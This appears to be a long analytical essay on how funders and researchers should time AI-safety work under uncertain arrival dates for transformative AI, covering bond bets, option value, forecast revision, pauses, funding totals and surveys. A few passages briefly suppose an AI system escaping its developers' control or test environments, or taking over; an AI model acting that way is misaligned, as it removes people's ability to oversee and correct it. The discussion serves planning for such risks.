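In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong. According to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), interest rates as of March 2026 still did not reflect the growth that Silicon Valley expects.

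A funder who accepts the argument and expects early arrival could bet against long-term bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. A 30-year bond that pays everything at the end loses about 45% of its value if its rate rises by two percentage points. The bet pays as soon as other investors change their minds, which may be years before arrival, so the fund would have more time to spend the gain than if it waited for AI companies' profits.

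It is doubtful, though, that interest rates would rise. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, by Andrews and Farboodi, found that long-term US bond rates typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, this means investors came to expect less growth, thought extreme outcomes less likely, or both. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, offers a reason to distrust that model. In his paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero and the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. People who may lose their wages to AI have reason to want safe savings, which pushes rates down.

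So economists disagree about which way rates would move, and a fund that bet against bonds could lose money in the scenario it feared. For the same reason, the low rates are only weak evidence that the technology will arrive late. They do make borrowing cheap, which helps a donor who expects income in the 2030s and wants to spend some of it now.

#### If money still matters afterwards

The results of both the spending models and the worked example depend on the assumption that arrival makes money useless. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) considers the opposite possibility, that a household's wealth at arrival determines how much AI labour it controls from then on. Households would then compete to save, and in the paper's baseline they accept lower returns on productive investment to get a larger share of AI labour later.

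If that also applies to charitable funds, they should spend more slowly and hedge more readily. If a dollar keeps half its value after arrival, the fund should discount at only half the hazard rate, so with γ = 1 and a constant hazard of 6%, it should spend 3% a year instead of 6%. In the worked example, if a dollar left over after early arrival does half as much good as a dollar spent when arrival is late, the AI-heavy asset becomes the better holding once the fund can spend 20% of its money in time, instead of 33%. But a fund that aims to prevent an AI takeover cannot count on this, because its money would keep its value only in futures without a takeover.

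## What is it worth to keep options open and revise the plan?

A fund that saves some of its money from 2026 until 2029 can spend it using what people have learned in between. Option value is the extra good a choice is expected to do because it leaves someone able to act on later information. It can justify a choice that looks slightly worse today, provided the information comes while there is still time to use it.

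### Choices that nobody can undo

Economists usually trace the theory to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). A typical case is a valley that a government could flood for a dam. If the government waits, it can still build the dam later, but if it floods the valley and then learns that people would have valued the valley more than the electricity, it cannot get the valley back.

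Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, sets out a simple two-period version of Arrow and Fisher's model. Suppose the dam is worth 10 in each period. The valley is worth 9 in the first period and, with equal probability, either 4 or 14 in the second.

| Plan | First period | Second period (expected) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
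| Wait, then decide without new information | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Wait, then decide after learning the valley's value | 9 | 12 | 21 |

A planner who ignores the chance to learn will build now. One who expects to learn will wait, because half the time she will find that the valley is worth 14 and keep it. Ignoring interest, the dam's advantage in the first period has to exceed

chance of regretting the dam × loss if she regrets it = 0.5 × (14 − 10) = 2

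and it is only 1. Graham-Tomasi distinguishes this hurdle of 2 from the value of the information, which is 21 − 20 = 1. The hurdle tells her how much better an irreversible choice must look today. The value of the information tells her how much she should pay to get it.

The theory is firmest for all-or-nothing choices like this one. When a planner can also choose how much to build, several economists have found cases where the prospect of learning increases early investment instead of reducing it. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that these exceptions are rarer than earlier papers suggested.

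In their 1994 book on investment, Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies. Most investments are hard to reverse, so a company that can postpone building a factory holds something like a financial option, which gives its owner the right but not the duty to buy later. Building the factory uses up the option, so the expected profits have to cover the option's value as well as the construction costs. Dixit and Pindyck stress that waiting brings better but never complete information.

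With an arriving technology, unlike in these cases, the planner can lose the chance to act by waiting. The valley will still be there next year, but a year in which nobody trained safety researchers can't be recovered. Keeping options open can therefore mean starting something now. Founding a research field in 2027 takes money and time, but it gives people in 2035 choices they would not otherwise have.

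### Acting first and learning later: the climate example

Climate policy has a similar conflict, because cutting emissions too early wastes money on equipment that people may not need, while cutting too late does lasting damage. In *The Greenhouse Debate*, Manne and Richels (1995) looked for a hedging strategy that balances the two risks.

Manne's *Hedging Strategies for Global Carbon Dioxide Abatement* compared seven economic models, including the one he built with Richels. He likened the problem to driving in fog, where a sensible speed depends on how far ahead the driver can see and how quickly she can brake. Each model had a base case and a very bad case, in which the climate was more sensitive to carbon dioxide and warming did 7.8 times as much economic damage. The bad case had a probability of 0.25%, and just after 2020 people would learn which case was true.

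If people had known from the start that the bad case was true, the carbon price in a typical model would have been about $100 a ton in 2000, compared with about $10 in the base case. Without that knowledge, the price in most models was $5 to $10, and emissions kept rising until 2020. If people then learned that the bad case was true, the price jumped above $100, and in some models above $1,000, and emissions fell rapidly. Manne warned that this was not a case for doing nothing. Along with the modest early tax, he recommended research into the climate and low-carbon technology, which would make a later change of course cheaper.

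The small early effort depends on two assumptions that fit AI poorly. First, the bad case had a probability of 1 in 400, but Ord gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. Second, people in the models learned the truth while they could still respond. Yohe (2018), in *Hedging and tolerable windows*, notes that in most models, hedging against unlikely disasters added little to the best carbon tax. But he found that a strict limit on the pace and amount of warming seemed to justify unusually severe early cuts in emissions. An arrival date is more like this strict limit, because most work finished after it is worth little.

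### When is it better to hold a reserve?

Suppose a group can start now on work suited to early arrival, or hold its resources until it gets a signal about the arrival date. The technology arrives before the signal with probability q. Otherwise, the signal is equally likely to be "soon" or "far".

| | Arrival before the signal | Signal says "soon" | Signal says "far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start early work now | 10 | 10 | 2 |
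| Hold a reserve | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The early start has an expected value of 10q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 4q, and the reserve has an expected value of 8(1 − q). The reserve is better only if

8(1 − q) > 6 + 4q

which means that q must be below 1/6.

Under Ord's distribution, the chance of arrival reaches 1/6 after about 4.3 years, so a reserve is worth holding if the signal will come before then. Under Kokotajlo's earlier distribution, the signal has to come within about 1.7 years, so a group that shares his forecast should usually start now.

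The example supports Ord's warning in Forethought against waiting for certainty. If the signal nearly always comes too late, q is close to 1, and the reserve is worth almost nothing. A group can benefit from waiting without certainty, but only if the signal is fairly reliable and comes early enough.

To see how reliable the signal needs to be, suppose it is sometimes wrong, and a reserve spent on the wrong kind of work achieves 2 instead of 8.

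| How often the signal is right | Reserve is better if q is below | Latest useful signal (Ord) | Latest useful signal (Kokotajlo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 17% | 4.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 90% | 12% | 3.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 80% | 7% | 2.2 years | 9 months |
| 70% | 2% | 7 months | 2 months |
| Two thirds or less | Never | None | None |

Real signals about AI are probably nearer the bottom of this table than the top. METR's November 2026 report was among the most informative so far, but forecasters who had read it still disagreed about what would happen in 2027. A group could reasonably wait a few months for a report like that, but holding back all its work for several years would be reasonable only for a much clearer signal than anyone has described.

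A slower transition makes a reserve more attractive. If AI changes the world over several years, a late start may still achieve something. Suppose the reserve achieves 4 instead of 0 when the technology arrives before the signal. The reserve is then better if q is below 25%, which on Ord's distribution means the signal can come as late as year six. Slower change would also give people more time to notice it, making a useful signal before arrival more likely.

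A group that expects a signal, like the funder in Cook and Corlouer's model who knows that an alarm will sound, still has work to do before the signal comes.

### What stays flexible

Money can pay for almost any kind of work, but it takes time to spend well. General skills, such as statistics, clear writing or managing a team, are useful under more forecasts than detailed knowledge of one company's current models, and they are useful under most. A policy researcher who is unsure about the arrival date can learn what she needs for the reporting rules and, where possible, choose the parts that will also help her in a later job.

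Health is also an asset that people can use up early. Ord compares the work to a race that may be either a sprint or a marathon. Suppose someone spends three years working 30% more than she can sustain, and the exhaustion lowers her output for the next eight. The extra effort is worthwhile only if it lowers her later output by less than about 15% under Ord's distribution of arrival dates, or about 23% under Kokotajlo's. So even someone with short timelines should avoid a pace that would halve her later output.

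A failed prediction can quickly destroy a reputation that took years to build. By Kokotajlo's own numbers, anyone who reduced his earlier forecast to its most likely year, 2028, had a 73% chance of looking wrong. Ord warns that people may dismiss the wider community as well as the person who named the date, so someone who names a year to get attention also risks other people's credibility.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a similar risk in calls to pause AI. If governments ignore the calls and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who made them, even if the danger was real.

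Saying nothing also does harm, because officials cannot prepare for a danger that nobody has told them about. It is better to give them a probability with a range of dates, and to say beforehand what would change the forecast. If nothing happens in five years, "a one in five chance within five years" will still have been a reasonable forecast, unlike "AGI by 2028."

Some early bets close off options in other ways. For example, a student who leaves university for an urgent project may find it hard to return. Such a bet can still be right, but as in the dam example, its expected benefit has to exceed the chance of regretting the choice multiplied by the loss in that case.

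### What if nothing happens for five years?

A planner who adopts Ord's distribution in 2026 already has a rule for revising it. If the technology has not arrived by 2031, she can drop the 20% of the distribution that lay in those years and rescale the rest. The chance of arrival in the next seven years is then

1 − S(12)/S(5) = 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 37.5%

In 2026, the chance of arrival in the first seven years was about 30%. After five years without arrival, the chance in the next seven would be about half on Kokotajlo's earlier distribution, so she should think those years are more dangerous than the first seven looked at the start.

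But her median would also move further away, from 2038 (12 years off) in 2026 to around 2050 (about 19 years off) in 2031, because half of the remaining probability lies in Ord's long tail of late dates. Near-term preparation becomes somewhat more urgent and long projects also become safer, so it would be a mistake for a group to abandon either because of the quiet years.

This calculation uses only the fact that the technology has not arrived. By 2031 she will also know how capable AI has become, how quickly it is improving and whether governments have slowed it down, and that evidence could easily matter more.

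Years without transformative AI also give her evidence about which forecasters to trust. Suppose she started with the earlier mixture, with two thirds of the weight on Ord's forecast and one third on the November 2026 forecasts. If 2028 begins without transformative AI, she should lower the weight on the November forecasts from 33% to about 21%, because they gave that outcome even odds while Ord thought it very likely. The drop is substantial, but it wouldn't justify ignoring the people who made the November forecasts.

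Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, points out that a person should not expect her credence to move in a particular direction. If she is confident that next month's news will move her forecast earlier, she should move it now. She can still expect her forecast to change, as long as the possible changes balance out on average.

### Review dates and triggers

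Planners can review the plan on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, and agree on a few events that would prompt an immediate review. This is a practical compromise between changing the plan after every announcement and never changing it.

Bostrom's model of safety testing shows why it helps to plan a response to evidence instead of choosing a date. A developer has a system that can outperform humans but does not know whether the risk of catastrophe is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Safety work lowers the risk, and each time it falls by a further 20%, the developer runs a test that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. This policy does better than any launch date chosen at the start.

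Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision. This is a good reason to agree on triggers in advance. Once someone has spent two years on a book, she may find reasons to dismiss evidence that it will be too late.

A good trigger is an event that other people can check, and it comes with a specific action. The policy researcher might write down the following before she starts her book:

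| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| Credible evidence that AI has largely replaced software engineers at a leading company | Publish the main arguments as short papers within two months |
| A binding agreement between major governments to slow AI development | Return to the slower research that she had cut from the book |
| The ministry announces that it will rewrite its AI rules next year | Stop work on the book until the new rules are finished |
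| Two years pass with none of these events | Continue, and review the forecast |

She can also calculate how bad the news must be before she gives up. Suppose the book needs one more year of her work and will take effect in three years, while the reporting rules would also need a year of work and would take effect at once. If the book would do three times as much good, she should switch only if

S(3)/S(1) < 1/3

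where the years now run from the date of the review. That requires a yearly chance of arrival above about 42% in the second and third years. The threshold would be lower if work does more good when arrival is early. But neither of the distributions that she used at the start comes close to 42%, so only strong new evidence should make her abandon a book that is nearly finished.

### How much are better forecasts worth?

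Information has value only if it could lead someone to act differently. Cook tested this with an extension of the spending model he had built with Corlouer. He imagined a funder unsure whether timelines are short (median 2027) or medium (median 2039), and calculated how much the funder would gain by correcting a confident mistake and changing the spending schedule to match. The two middle columns show roughly the chance that AGI goes well.

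| Model | Mistake corrected | Old schedule | New schedule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Expected medium timelines, but they are short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Money | Expected short timelines, but they are medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Skills and staff | Expected medium timelines, but they are short | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Skills and staff | Expected short timelines, but they are medium | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

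Cook's summary gives gains of 40% and 20% and assigns the larger to the funder who wrongly expected medium timelines. His worked figures and later discussion instead support assigning it to the funder who was wrongly confident in short timelines. That order fits the theory of irreversible choices, because money spent in a rush is unavailable in the 2030s.

A better forecast brought almost no gain if it changed the funder's credence in short timelines by less than 10 percentage points, and little gain even if it moved that credence from 40% to 60%. A group can therefore probably leave its plan alone if its credence has moved from 45% to 50%, but it should review the plan if it was nearly certain and no longer is.

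Cook expected the gains to be smaller in a version that allowed for uncertainty about his inputs. He also thought the whole field was spending too slowly even for medium timelines. If he was right, funders in 2022 should have spent faster whichever forecast they believed, so a better forecast would not have changed that decision.

The policy researcher can use a similar calculation to find the most time worth spending on forecasts. Suppose again that the rules are worth 1 and the book is worth 3, but that the book is worth nothing if the technology arrives within five years.

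| | Ord | Kokotajlo's earlier distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice without more information | 2.4 | 1.35 |
| With a perfect forecast | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Gain | 8% | 41% |

A perfect forecast is worth a lot to someone with Kokotajlo's view, because it has a better than even chance of changing her mind. It is worth less if she holds Ord's view, because she will write the book in most cases anyway. No real forecast is perfect, so she should probably spend weeks on forecasting rather than a year.

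### Work that changes the arrival date

People can influence the arrival date as well as predict it. Work on a treaty, a law or an agreement between companies might slow development, which would give every long-term project more time to finish.

If a policy delays arrival by two years, whatever the original date, a project that takes d years to pay off is in time whenever the technology would otherwise have arrived more than d − 2 years from now. Its chance of being in time rises from S(d) to S(d − 2).

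| Payoff delay | Ord | Ord, with a two-year delay | Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo, with a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 5 years | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 12 years | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Delaying the technology gives everyone's projects more time. Suppose that 1,100 people, roughly the number working full-time on AI safety in 2025, each have a five-year project of equal value. On Ord's distribution, a two-year delay raises each project's chance of finishing in time by 10 percentage points. A campaign with a 1% chance of causing that delay therefore adds, in expectation, 1,100 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 1.1 projects that finish in time. The same effort spent on one more five-year project would add 0.8.

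That comparison assumes that the campaign cannot make things worse. But it could also bring arrival forward, for example by convincing governments that they are in a race. If arrival came two years earlier, each project's chance of being in time would fall from 0.80 to about 0.70, and even a 1% chance of this would cancel the campaign's expected gain. Research that makes AI safer but also helps companies build it faster can lose its expected gain in the same way.

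#### The calls for a pause, and the cost of delay

Some people want a delay of far more than two years. Bostrom begins his 2026 paper with the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. Others argue that even a 1 in 10 chance of human extinction would justify stopping indefinitely.

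Bostrom replies that stopping would also cause deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing. If it would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, a two-year delay would cause about 124 million deaths, or 1.5% of the world's population. On that assumption, the delay prevents more deaths among people alive today than it causes only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

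His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and might live for another 1,400 with it, which is what they could expect if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. An immediate launch then raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

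The more useful question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's model, people face a constant yearly chance of dying before launch, so each year of waiting has a cost. They should wait as long as another year makes a launch safer by more than that. With his mortality figures and an initial risk of 50%, the best waits are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
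|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The longest waits before launch come when progress is moderate, because slow progress makes waiting pointless and fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Bostrom finds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, as does aversion to risk. A much better quality of life after launch shortens it.

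These waits are too short because they assume a life expectancy of 40 years with a constant death rate, which implies that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With that lower rate and an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 to about 20 years. That is too long, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older, so the best wait is probably between the two.

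The main disagreement is about whose lives count. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would see extinction as a far greater loss than a few years' delay. Bostrom's earlier work showed that, on that view, even very long delays could be justified if they reduced the risk of extinction. The 2026 figures therefore don't give someone who puts much weight on future people a reason to oppose a pause.

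#### When to use a delay

Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is usually when a company has built an extremely capable system but has not yet released it widely. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing about it, and he expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks and months. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts a few months to a few years. A late pause is as good for a book or a training programme as an early one of the same length, because both delay the arrival date by the same amount.

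An early pause could prevent a later one. If governments stop development in 2027 and nothing seems to come of it, people may refuse to stop again when it matters more. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress could be dangerously fast when it ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

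Some of these problems are more likely if governments have to improvise. To pause at the right moment, they would need to know which companies are training the most capable systems and have the legal power to inspect them. The policy researcher's reporting rules could provide part of this. The rules would not commit the ministry to slowing anything down, but without them it might be unable to do so when the evidence comes. This gives the rules an option value that is left out if only their immediate effects are compared.

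## Does the actual mix of work fit the uncertainty?

Ord thinks governments and the wider world hedge too little against early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have begun to bet on early arrival. He suspects this because he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones, though the number of pleas may not reflect how much of each kind of work is being done.

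A proper test would require data on how effort is divided among projects according to how long they should take to produce results. Nobody appears to have collected that data, so the evidence is indirect. Funders publish totals, and people in the field have answered surveys about their timelines and priorities. The 2025 count of about 1,100 people working on AI safety does not break them down by when their work should produce results.

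### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists these sums alongside those of other funders, as of 1 November. Many of its numbers are estimates, and it counts some money twice because funders give to each other.

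| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (wider remit than the figures above) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
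| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | $138 million |

The total rises from about $570 million to about $1.85 billion in a year, but it is not broken down by how long the work would take to produce results. An outsider could not break it down either because, according to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's public database leaves out its largest AI safety grant and the OpenAI Foundation has not published the list of grants it was finalising in June.

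The grants that funders have announced individually give a partial picture.

| Recipient | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research | $160 million | Not stated |
| Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory | Over $70 million | 2 years |
| Epoch AI, for data and forecasting | $68 million | 3 years |
| Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups | $50 million | 2 years |
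| An institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety | $10 million at first | Not stated |

A two-year grant can pay for work that takes ten years to have most of its effect, so the length of the grants does not show whether the funder has given up on slow work. But most of the recipients are organisations that will use the money to grow, which suggests that it has not. Kairos has doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. It started by supporting student groups, whose members may need years to become experienced researchers. According to Manifund, Astralis funds AI safety capacity in Europe and Asia, including China. Taylor and MacAskill expect work in China to matter more if the technology arrives late.

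Even if all of Astralis's money and a year of the Kairos grant went to slow work, they would make up only about 7% of the 2026 total. Nobody outside the funders knows how much of the other 93% goes to slow work.

Coefficient Giving says it is moving fast partly because of shorter timelines and partly because it expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be ready for them. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. This second reason supports starting growth work early, even for someone with Ord's median of 2038. One Coefficient Giving team, launched last year, works on what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The others divide their work by subject and hedge across timelines. If that description is accurate, the funder behind more than half of the total is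 hedging, though it gives no figures for how much each team spends.

#### Programmes that opened and closed

In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made grants since 2017, announced that they would close it. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, they thought they could achieve more with other work, unusual grants had become a legal burden, and they doubted that full-time grantmaking was the way to develop good judgement about fast-moving research. These reasons do not concern long timelines, although the fund's name might suggest that the closure did. About three quarters of the remaining $3.7 million will go to existing applicants and projects of the kind the fund already supported.

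Its successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, makes quick grants to early-stage projects. It aims to increase the number of organisations that can use the money it expects to arrive. The decisions are fast, but a new organisation can take a decade to reach its full effect. Coefficient Giving also combined a quick decision with a long-term project when it approved the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation.

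Manifund also reports that Coefficient Giving's grants for people changing careers moved to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, in September, and that Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. The bulletin gives no reason for the closure. None of these changes shows that a funder dropped a slow programme because it expected AI to arrive too soon.

### What people in the field believe

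The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* is the best recent evidence of beliefs about when AGI will arrive. In February 2026, before a meeting on existential risk, 59 of the attendees gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. They took AGI to mean AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

| Answer | Result |
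|---|---|
| Year with a 25% chance of AGI (48 answers) | Median 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | Median 2033; middle half of answers 2031 to 2036 |
| Even odds or better by 2030 | 22% of respondents |
| Even odds or better by 2035 | 73% of respondents |

If one person held both median answers, a five-year project started in 2026 would keep about two thirds of its value, so it would have to be about 1.5 times as good as an immediate project to match it. That threshold is higher than Ord's 1.25 but far from ruling out slow work. A community that put all its effort into work that assumes arrival before 2029 would be acting against what most of these respondents believed, although some have probably moved their forecasts earlier since.

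The organisers also asked where the community should put more or less effort. Respondents most favoured more work on preventing small groups from using AI to seize power, followed by work on improving the future beyond ensuring survival. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort on preventing takeover by AI itself, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. Taylor and MacAskill's leverage estimates similarly suggest that work on preventing takeover suits earlier scenarios and work on improving the future suits later ones.

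Respondents chose up to three fields that they thought deserved significantly more money or people. Advocacy, policy, pressure on companies, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest, while technical research ranked tenth of 14. None of these categories corresponds to a particular delay before the work pays off; a campaign for a law, for example, can take three months or fifteen years.

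The sample is also narrow. One reader guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking about AI safety and existential risk, and objected that the organisers had given them influential memos to read. Another pointed out that people who expect AGI late have less reason to join the field. A field selected this way will give early arrival more weight than AI researchers in general do, even if every member acts sensibly on their own forecast.

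### Is the field betting on early arrival?

Greenblatt's reply to Ord includes the strongest case for the field's emphasis on early arrival. He gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. If a project is worthless once that happens, one with a five-year delay keeps half its value. If work also does three times as much good when arrival is early, the slow project has to be about 3.3 times as good as one that takes a year. Some projects are that much better, but Greenblatt thinks most people, or at least most of the field's talent, should focus on short timelines.

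He is least sure about work to improve the future beyond avoiding takeover. Such work may have more leverage if the technology arrives late, which he doubts, though he says he is very uncertain. Respondents to the February survey wanted more of this work, so the disagreement affects a substantial part of the field's plans.

Another reader accepted Ord's broad timelines but denied that the field is well hedged against early arrival. In this reader's view, too many people are trying to make AI safe and too few are trying to slow it down, even though a shorter deadline makes technical success less likely. The reader had also seen almost no research on how to solve other problems caused by AI if it arrived soon. If this is right, Ord's question about the amount of early-focused work covers only part of the problem, because a community can spend most of its effort on early arrival and still leave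 the most useful preparation undone.

In the discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a participant defended concentration on different grounds. They wished effective altruism were large enough to hedge more, but thought that a movement with a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year could reasonably concentrate them on one neglected problem. This argument depends on the movement being small. AI safety now has more than a thousand full-time workers and is expected to receive nearly $2 billion this year, so it is large enough to prepare for several possible arrival dates at once.

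The growth in funding also affects leverage. If money for AI safety keeps rising this fast, people will do far more work before a late arrival than before an early one, which makes direct work on the early case more valuable by comparison. However, tripling the money does not triple the work, because Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time, and people at the February meeting broadly agreed that the field was short of talent.

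#### How demanding is Ord's guess?

Ord guesses that a best option taking 5 to 10 years would remain the best about half the time. This would be true only if the typical advantage of these slow options over the best quick option equals the break-even ratio. The ratios below compare a slow project with one that takes a year, and again assume that work does three times as much good if the technology arrives within five years.

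| Payoff delay of the slow option | Typical advantage needed (Ord) | Typical advantage needed (Kokotajlo's earlier distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 10 years | 2.3 times | 6.7 times |

Ord's guess is plausible under his own forecast, but under Kokotajlo's it would require most people with slow plans to have exceptional ones. Nobody has measured these advantages, and people are poor judges of careers they have not yet had. A career adviser could collect useful data by asking clients to estimate the value of both options before they choose, and again five years later.

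Published advice varies more than the pleas Ord describes. Forethought and Delaney each recommend different time horizons for people in different positions, and in his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord rejected blanket advice to choose only projects that produce results within a year or two. No one knows how many people follow any of this advice.

### Are governments preparing for early arrival?

Surveys of experts only loosely support Ord's view that governments hedge too little. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts, most of whom think that AI governance is failing. Three quarters expect companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over states. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, respondents to a national security survey lacked confidence that current or proposed measures to constrain AI matched the risk. The support is loose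 because both surveys measure dissatisfaction, and a government could also disappoint experts by preparing badly for every date.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, said that some officials already have short or broad timelines, but that their beliefs have almost no effect on what their governments do. If that is common, better forecasts will change little unless governments also find ways to act faster.

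#### Laws that start later

A law's start date is better evidence, because it sets the earliest point at which the protection can begin. The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Illinois's audit requirement also starts in 2027 or 2028.

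For protection that has to be in place when the technology arrives, the basic rule applies, and the payoff delay is the time until the protection first has a real effect. The table counts from November 2026 and treats the two older forecasts as if they dated from that month. The last row covers a hypothetical audit duty that begins in January 2028 and produces its first results a year later.

| First effect | In time (Ord) | In time (Kokotajlo's earlier distribution) | Share of arrivals within five years that come first |
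|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 0.96 | 0.89 | About 20% |
| August 2028 | 0.94 | 0.83 | About 30% |
| January 2029 | 0.93 | 0.79 | Just under 40% |

The last column is more worrying than the middle columns, which alone would make the dates look safe to a minister, and it is nearly the same on both forecasts. A rule meant to protect people if the technology arrives early would miss about three in ten of those cases if it started in August 2028. On the November forecasts, read as an even chance of arrival before 2028, it would miss at least half of all cases.

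The same numbers show when a delay is worthwhile. Postponing a duty from now until December 2027 gives companies and regulators time to agree on standards. To justify the delay in terms of protection at arrival, that time has to make the rule 4% more effective on Ord's forecast, 12% more effective on Kokotajlo's and twice as effective on the November forecasts. The improvement also has to make up for the ordinary harms that continue during the extra year.

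A law that takes effect before transformative AI arrives can still fail to address its risks. For example, a rule on how employers use AI to choose staff may help job applicants a great deal but do nothing to stop an AI system from escaping its developers' control. A government that counts every AI law as preparation for transformative AI will overestimate how well it has hedged.

#### Covering the gap

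Some measures can start within months. A government can require incident reports in its own contracts with AI companies, rehearse what ministers would do if a dangerous system escaped, and ask companies to let in outside evaluators voluntarily, as Anthropic did with METR. Memos at the February meeting proposed such crisis plans and exercises.

Private money can help too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies under independent supervision. Manifund reports that the inspections would check AI systems before release for risks such as escaping their test environments. A funder can offer such a prize before a legislature acts, but companies still have to agree to take part.

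Suppose an interim measure starts in three months, gives 30% as much protection as a law that begins in August 2028, and ends when the law takes over. It would raise expected protection against arrival in the next five years by about 11% on Ord's forecast and 12% on Kokotajlo's. That is a good use of officials' time if the measure takes less than a tenth of the work that the law took. A weak interim measure is therefore worth having, but it is a poor substitute for the law.

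### What past long-term bets can teach

Ord cites three projects he watched closely as evidence for long-term work: Giving What We Can, the field of AI governance and *The Precipice*. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe had to explain the idea of AI governance to him, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners whose advice governments want. Ord hesitated to start *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close, but readers working on the largest risks now tell him it inspired them.

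These cases show that long projects can succeed before the technology arrives. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because Ord chose them after he knew how they had turned out. If he had watched 30 long projects, he would almost certainly have seen at least three great successes if each project had a 50% chance of one, but he would still have had a 59% chance of seeing three or more if each had only a 10% chance. Seeing at least three is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely at the higher success rate.

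It is also hard to know what the projects changed. AI governance grew in a decade when AI became important, and governments would have wanted advisers anyway. A participant in the discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot* even suspects that events would have been much the same without the AI safety movement. Companies, for example, had their own reasons to study how their models work, because customers dislike a black box. That is speculation too, but a fair estimate of V has to subtract what would have happened without the project.

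A better record would list long projects when they begin and follow all of them, including those their founders abandon. No such list seems to exist for AI safety. The known failures are as unrepresentative as the successes, and the most prominent ones happened for reasons unrelated to arrival dates. FTX's collapse destroyed much of the money that effective altruists had expected to spend over decades. The Long-Term Future Fund made many grants over nine years and ended because its managers wanted to do other things.

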